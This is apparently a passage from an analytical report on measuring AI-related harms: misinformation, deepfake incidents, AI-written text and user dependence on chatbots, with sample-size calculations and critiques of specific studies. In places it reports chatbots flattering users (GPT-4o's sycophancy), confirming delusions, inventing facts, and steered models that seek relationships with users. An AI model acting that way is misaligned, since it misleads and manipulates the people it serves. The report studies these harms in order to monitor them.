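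After a year of stable data, analysts could apply a CUSUM chart to the number of cases per patient asked. The first response to an alarm can be mild. Staff could read the new cases, rerun a fixed set of triage tests on the current chatbots, and remind clinicians to ask patients what advice they have had.

### How many cases it would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in cases between two periods of equal length, at the usual 5% significance level, analysts need about 25 cases in the first period and 50 in the second. If cases cluster, for example after news stories, so that the variance of the counts is twice the mean, analysts need about twice as many cases in each period.

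Vanderbilt recorded about one case a month after GPT-4o's release. At that rate, one centre would need two years to collect the roughly 24 cases required for each period being compared. Comparing one quarter with the next would take about eight centres of the same size, or two if routine questions uncovered five times as many cases.

The matched comparison needs similar numbers of cases, so the number of patients depends on how common the outcome is.

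| Rate among non-users | Rate among users | Patients needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.013% | 0.026% | 181,000 |

Readmission or delayed treatment would probably belong in the first two rows, which a few large hospitals could manage. An outcome as rare as Vanderbilt's recorded cases would require a national network.

Clinics can't question patients who stay at home, so the monitor also needs a survey. Gallup's question about skipped visits is a good start, but it needs a second interview a month later to ask whether the problem went away or became urgent. About 340 of Gallup's 2,407 recent users had skipped a visit. If 5% of those later needed urgent care, the survey would find 17 cases. A baseline of 25 cases would require about 3,600 recent users.

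## Tracking misinformation

A false claim written by AI does harm only if people see it, believe it and act on it. Production, exposure, belief and action need separate indicators, because a large change in one may barely affect the next. Suppose AI raises the number of false posts about a vaccine from 1,000 to 10,000 a month, but people spend no more time reading, so the average post gets 110 views instead of 1,000. Total views would rise by only 10%, from 1 million to 1.1 million a month.

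| | Possible indicator | Who can measure it now | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Share of new texts that AI wrote, or chatbots' error rate | Outside researchers | AI-written text may be true |
| Exposure | Share of views that go to false AI-written posts | Platforms | Requires a classifier that recognises such posts |
| Belief | Share of people who accept a fixed set of false claims | Survey organisations | People may not know that AI was the source |
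| Action | Vaccinations, or money lost to fraud | Health departments, police and banks | Many other causes |

Most of the evidence so far concerns production, which researchers can study without a platform's help.

### A break in deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues dated the rise in incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI, to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Their analysis covered 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from March 2017 to September 2025 and described in 1,114 news reports. To find the date, they:

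1. Estimated exposure from the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools, halving a star's weight every 24 months.
2. Fitted a regression that predicts each month's incidents from exposure, a curved trend over time, and Google searches for "deepfake", which stand in for publicity.
3. Calculated ln(observed incidents / predicted incidents) for each month. This "excess" is positive when there are more incidents than predicted.
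4. Used the changepoint method PELT to find lasting shifts in the excess.

From March 2022, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean over the remaining 43 months.

But nobody could have had a year's warning at the time. The regression's trend was based on data up to September 2025, so the prediction for March 2022 depended partly on the later surge. The database also recorded only about 0.7 incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or roughly ten in 15 months, which left very little to analyse.

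The date of the break also depends on the settings.

| Version of the analysis | Main rise |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis, with stars halving in weight every 24 months | March 2022 |
| Later check, also with 24 months | September 2021 |
| Stars halving in weight every 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Lower penalty for each break, giving five segments | January 2023 |

The first two rows appear to use the same settings, yet their dates are six months apart. In the last row, the jump comes when the raw count surged, so it gives no early warning. From February 2025, that version also shows the excess falling almost back to its mean because the tools had gained so many stars, even though incidents had reached a record 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues preferred the March 2022 version because its three segments appeared at half of the 20 penalties they tried. Incidents clearly became more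 common after 2022, but the data don't establish when the risk changed or whether it stayed high for 43 months.

Their explanation for the break doesn't fit the date either. They say it coincided with the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two easy face-swapping tools. But Roop's GitHub project dates from 28 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion*. The tools came 14 and 17 months too late to cause a rise in March 2022, though they may have added to the surge in 2023.

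The inputs are weak too. GitHub stars miss commercial voice-cloning services that publish no code. The adjustment for publicity is uncertain. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but this could have been chance (p = 0.12). News reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, since the database counts an academic demonstration and a multi-million-dollar fraud as one incident each. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases over-represent events reported in English.

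The analysis also does not provide a firm baseline for the future. Abraham and colleagues fitted three forecasting models to the incident counts, and the models projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Did any intervention work?

Abraham and colleagues also examined 22 laws, platform policies and other initiatives, comparing the average excess in the three months before and after each one. The table shows four of the results in standard deviations, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

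| Intervention | Before | After | Change | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| TikTok policy update, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

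They conclude that TikTok's policy reduced the risk because a platform controls what its users can post, and that international agreements lack that kind of control.

That reasoning is plausible, but the TikTok result is poor evidence for it. In 2020 the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a typical three-month window would contain one incident or none. The fall also began in July 2020, a month before the policy, according to Abraham and colleagues' own changepoints. And if the fall after TikTok's update shows that the policy worked, the equally large rise after Facebook's deepfake detection challenge should show that the challenge made deepfakes more harmful. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the challenge led people to discover more cases, which is a good reason to distrust both results.

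### Counting excess words

A different method estimates how much text AI has helped to write. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts it from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The paper uses each word's frequency in biomedical abstracts from 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then measures how far the actual frequency exceeds the projection.

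In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, so AI had probably helped with at least that many. The words that surged in earlier years were mostly about a subject, such as "ebola" or "covid", but nearly all those that surged in 2024 were style words, which suggests a change in how people wrote. Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. The surplus was 13.6% of all abstracts for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4% for a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts that year.

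This is a minimum, partly because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this with the formula

AI-assisted share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The formula divides the surplus of 17 percentage points by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, which gives 25%. The share of abstracts written with AI assistance is exactly 25% if all of them contained "these", and higher if some did not.

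Using many words at once gave much higher estimates for the 1.2 million open-access papers they studied:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

In simulations, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. The results also roughly match a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write.

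### Why the signal fades

The expected frequency becomes less reliable each year. If people start using words typical of AI text in their own writing, the method counts that writing as AI-assisted. For example, if the share of human-written abstracts containing "these" had risen to 40%, the minimum above would fall from 25% to 17%.

The opposite error occurs when AI-assisted texts no longer contain the words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows "delve" and "intricate" declining in research abstracts after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT in spring 2024, while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Writers may have started deleting the best-known words, or the models may have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, argues that the models changed, because only some of the typical words declined. *Beyond Via* (2026)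 also finds that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) finds that far more style words have risen and then fallen since AI writing tools arrived than before, and considers both explanations possible.

An analyst who tracked only the word "delve" would have concluded that AI writing was declining while it was still spreading. Broader measures are more reliable. At the computing conference, the shift towards denser wording and a wider vocabulary had not reversed by 2026.

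Even a perfect estimate of how much text is AI-written would not measure misinformation. Many scientists use AI to polish their English, and the resulting text may be entirely accurate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers checked 100 articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of the others. They found none in the remaining 59% of the articles labelled AI-generated.

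About 9% of new articles in American newspapers are partly or wholly AI-generated, according to research cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). If the same error rates applied to all newspaper articles, 3.7% would be AI-generated and contain an invented claim, and 4.6% would be human-written and contain one. AI would account for a disproportionate share of the articles with invented claims, but less than half.

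### Auditing answers about the news

Chatbots also produce misinformation when they answer questions wrongly, and anyone can test them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest such tests. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe, and reviewed about 3,000 answers.

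The journalists found some problem in 81% of the answers, according to Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. The EBU (2025) reported a significant issue in 45%, a figure that counts poor sourcing as well as false statements. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Chatbots were also improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, according to the EBU.

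Suzgun and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they used that day's BBC reports in six languages to write 150 multiple-choice questions, and gave them to six chatbots that could search the web. Accuracy ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In a separate one-day test, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

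Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on questions containing a false assumption, and the worst of them accepted the assumption 64% of the time. This matters for surveillance because someone who has already heard a false claim may well include it in their question.

Later tests were more encouraging. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI-written summaries, although a language model made that judgement. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots.

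These error rates cannot be compared, because each audit counts something different. Repeating one test avoids this problem, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to do this. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand and found that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current.

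Companies could train their models on a fixed set of questions, and a fixed set would also miss new falsehoods. Fresh questions avoid both problems, but their difficulty varies with the day's news. A monitor should therefore use both fixed and fresh questions. With 150 fresh questions a day, as in Suzgun and colleagues' test, comparing two five-day periods would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a chatbot's error rate from 10% to 15%.

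### Does more supply matter?

Exposure to misinformation from AI assistants is still fairly limited. According to figures the EBU cites, 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news each week in 2025, as did 15% of those under 25. Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which about one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. These figures measure how many people use AI for news, not how many false claims they see.

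Evidence about whether people believe false answers is even weaker. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, about half say they have come across news there that they thought was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. But someone who believes a false answer won't report it as inaccurate, so the first figure could fall because chatbots had become more convincing. Few people seem to check the answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four users say they click through to the links ChatGPT provides.

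Sceptics doubt that a larger supply of misinformation will change much. People who want false claims could already find plenty before AI, and everyone else has limited time and mostly sees what platforms and familiar sources show them. On this view, most new false posts will go unread, as in the vaccine example above. Chatbots might even reduce false beliefs, since they corrected most of the propaganda in Huo's test.

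A chatbot's false answer can mislead people without competing for their attention or relying on demand for falsehoods, because the user asked for the answer and wanted the truth. This is the best reply to the argument that those two limits contain misinformation. Suzgun and colleagues also cite experiments in which conversations with AI shifted people's political attitudes, and in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Harm can also be serious without being widespread. A deepfake fraud can succeed with one victim, and Hindi speakers may get worse answers even if answers are good on average.

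The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for posts on social media than for chatbots' answers. No evidence here shows that AI has increased the number of people who hold false beliefs, but no regular measurement would have detected such an increase.

To track misinformation, researchers could survey a representative sample each quarter, asking people whether they accept a fixed set of true and false claims and how often they use chatbots. Comparing two samples of about 3,800 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who believe a false claim about a vaccine. If platforms also published the share of views that go to false AI-written posts, researchers could see whether exposure rose before belief did. Health departments already record vaccinations, but these records are a less direct measure of belief because uptake also depends on supply, cost and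 how worried people are about the disease.

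## Tracking dependence on AI

"Dependence" can mean at least three harms. A user may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, defer to its judgment over their own, or lose a skill because it does the work. The draft definition, which counts people who have tried to cut down, failed, and suffered real harm, fits emotional dependence best. It may miss the other two. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband may never try to cut down, and a doctor who relies on AI may not notice that she has become worse at spotting disease herself.

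| | What separates it from heavy use | Best available measure | Main gap in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional dependence | Losing access causes distress, or the chatbot displaces people | Questionnaire | Few checks against real impairment |
| Surrender of judgment | The user accepts the chatbot's verdicts on personal matters without weighing them | Classifier that reads conversations | One person's ratings of 50 conversations |
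| Loss of skill | Performance without AI falls below its earlier level | Test without AI | Few studies, with conflicting results |

### Questionnaires

Researchers have written at least six questionnaires on dependence on AI. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) describes one of the most useful, the LLM-D12, which has six questions on instrumental dependence (needing AI to get things done) and six on relational dependence (needing it as a companion). Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested a translation on 387 regular users with an average age of 25. Such a test can show whether the questions work together as a scale, but not whether high scorers are worse off or whether pensioners would understand the questions the same way.

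*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a 20-question scale that separates types of reliance by whether the student keeps control of the ideas and how critically the student checks the AI's output. The scale's developers did not formally calculate experts' ratings of each question's relevance.

Average scores can hide a serious problem in a small group. In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, described below, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. If 2% of people went from 1.5 to 4, the average would rise by just 0.05. A monitor should therefore count the people above a fixed score.

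### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of people surrendering their judgment to AI is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. The researchers used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on three risks. The table gives the rates Anthropic published.

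| Risk | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted values | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The model also rated four warning signs, including reliance. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance, meaning the user seemed unable to function without AI.

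To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all three risks and four warning signs, which made 350 ratings. The classifier matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Even an error of one level can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare category. Moderate cases of distorted belief were about five times as common as severe ones. If the classifier rated one in ten truly moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for about half of the severe rate. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out.

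The classifier also processes only one conversation at a time, so it could miss an office worker who asks for help with every email in a separate chat, and it could count a distressed user many times.

### Are the rates rising?

Anthropic says that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common. Anthropic bases this on the separate set of user-rated conversations described earlier, which showed a sharp rise around June 2025. The December sample can't show a trend because it covers a single week.

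The sharp rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, so the release alone probably doesn't explain it. Signs of actual harm rose that summer but fell by the end of the period.

A change in users could also explain the rise. More of the rated conversations came from vulnerable users, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have changed which conversations people rate, which could produce a rise even within a single topic. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations about relationships include 60 disempowering ones and 400 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though there are still only 60 disempowering conversations.

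The evidence therefore supports a rise among rated conversations, but not yet among all conversations. Anthropic could check whether the rise is general by applying the same classifier to a random sample of all conversations every month, before it deletes them.

Satisfaction scores would not help track dependence, just as thumbs-up ratings failed to reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but partly because the classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign of that harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

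### Trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The questionnaires included standard scales for loneliness and emotional dependence, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

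| Comparison | Effect on loneliness (scale of 1–4) | Effect on emotional dependence (scale of 1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 |

All of these effects are small. They are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, although people with a voice version talked for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment itself changed weakens the benefit of random assignment.

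Loneliness fell slightly over the trial, and so did time spent with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone who had a bad month may have talked more. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

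A later trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), adjusted a model's internal activity to make the chatbot seek a relationship with users or avoid one. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only four points more by the 20th conversation. They also made people about six points sadder, on average, when conversations ended. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

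Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependence. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because 25% of people would fit the pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

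Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games and followed up with participants four weeks later. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Returning to an app every day is therefore weak evidence of emotional dependence.

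None of these trials lasted long enough to detect harm that builds over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so unhappiness may have come first. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with later well-being.

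Zhang and colleagues also changed a question between surveys. The first survey asked users to choose their main reason for using chatbots, while the second asked them to rate each reason separately. The answers therefore can't show whether use for companionship grew. Monitoring such changes requires keeping the wording of questions the same.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, which they used only on some days. In colonoscopies without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool was introduced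 to 22.4% in the three months after.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the season, workload or a change in patients might explain the fall. Patients in the second period were younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more were men, which should increase it. Exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall.

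A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and 30.0% afterwards.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill might be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among its experienced doctors. Reliably detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in each period, or about five months at the pace of the four Polish clinics before AI.

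### What people do without AI

Losing access to AI can reveal dependence that people don't notice or admit. But anyone who loses a useful tool will work more slowly for a day, so the important questions are whether people recover, whether they can find a substitute, and whether the loss affects the rest of their lives.

Performance can even improve when people lose access to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers produced more and better work without the chatbot in the short analysis of Italy's ChatGPT ban that found no significant overall effect. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked knowledge workers to go without AI for four days and keep a diary, which revealed gaps in how they worked. Such a study can show what people use AI for, but four days is too short to tell a lost skill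 from a disrupted routine.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the trial, and 44% did so. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. However, many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so some may simply have been polite.

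The retirement of GPT-4o was a much larger withdrawal. OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and later announced that outside developers would lose access in February 2026, according to Keeman and Keeman. Some users felt they had lost a companion. One wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui", meaning the character they had talked to (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026)). Others complained only that the new model reasoned badly (*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025)).

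These posts show that strong attachment exists, but not how common it is, because users who didn't mind had little reason to post. Before retiring a model, a company could survey a random sample of its users about their sleep, mood and contact with other people, then repeat the survey a week and three months later. For comparison, it could give the same surveys to users of a model it was keeping. Distress that lasted three months would be much stronger evidence of dependence than a week of angry posts.

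### When reliance helps

Relying on AI is often sensible. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, and argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Companion chatbots may attract people who are already lonely. In research summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 90% of students who used one were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, and the chatbot may have been a vital support for some.

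Colonoscopy shows how doctors can lose skill while care improves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If this gain applied to the Polish doctors after their unaided rate had fallen to 22.4%, they would find adenomas in 30.5% of colonoscopies with AI, up from 28.4% before it was introduced. Patients would be better off overall as long as AI was available for at least 74% of examinations.

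Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (the same title as the Polish study), that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the job. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. This is good advice for other jobs too, because a fall in unaided performance matters most where AI may fail or be unavailable.

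### A monitor for dependence

A good monitor would combine a yearly panel, tests without AI and weekly usage totals.

The panel would ask the same adults the same questions every year, including the LLM-D12, questions based on the draft definition of dependence, and questions about how much time they spend with other people. It should include people who don't use AI. If 2% of adults met the definition, two surveys of 3,800 people each would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. If the panel lost members as fast as the Character.AI survey did, it would have to start with more than 10,000 people to keep 3,800 after a year. It should also recruit new members each year, since people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

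Tests of dependence on AI would measure skills that people still need when AI is unavailable. Office workers, for example, could write one short report with AI and another without it, in random order, and graders would score both without knowing which is which. Comparing two groups of about 400 people each would reliably detect a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation. Workers who rarely use AI should take the tests too, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

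A yearly survey can detect a trend but can't give rapid warning. Suppose that 2% of American adults meet the definition of dependence, and that this share begins to rise by 0.1 percentage points a month just after the January survey. By the next January it would reach 3.2%, or about 3 million more people, and the survey would probably detect the increase. If the analysis takes two months, the warning would come 14 months after the rise began. Spreading the same 3,800 interviews over the year would not help much, because each month's 317 interviews would find only about six cases at first.

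Usage totals reveal changes in dependence much faster. At the rate of severe reliance in the Claude study, a weekly sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 600 cases. Comparing two weekly samples could reliably detect a change of about 16%, provided the cases came from different users. Detecting slower growth would require a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up weekly deviations from a fixed baseline.

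These totals count only signs of dependence in conversations, so an alarm would still need checking. The first step could be to ask a new sample of users the panel's questions within a few weeks, instead of waiting for the next yearly survey.
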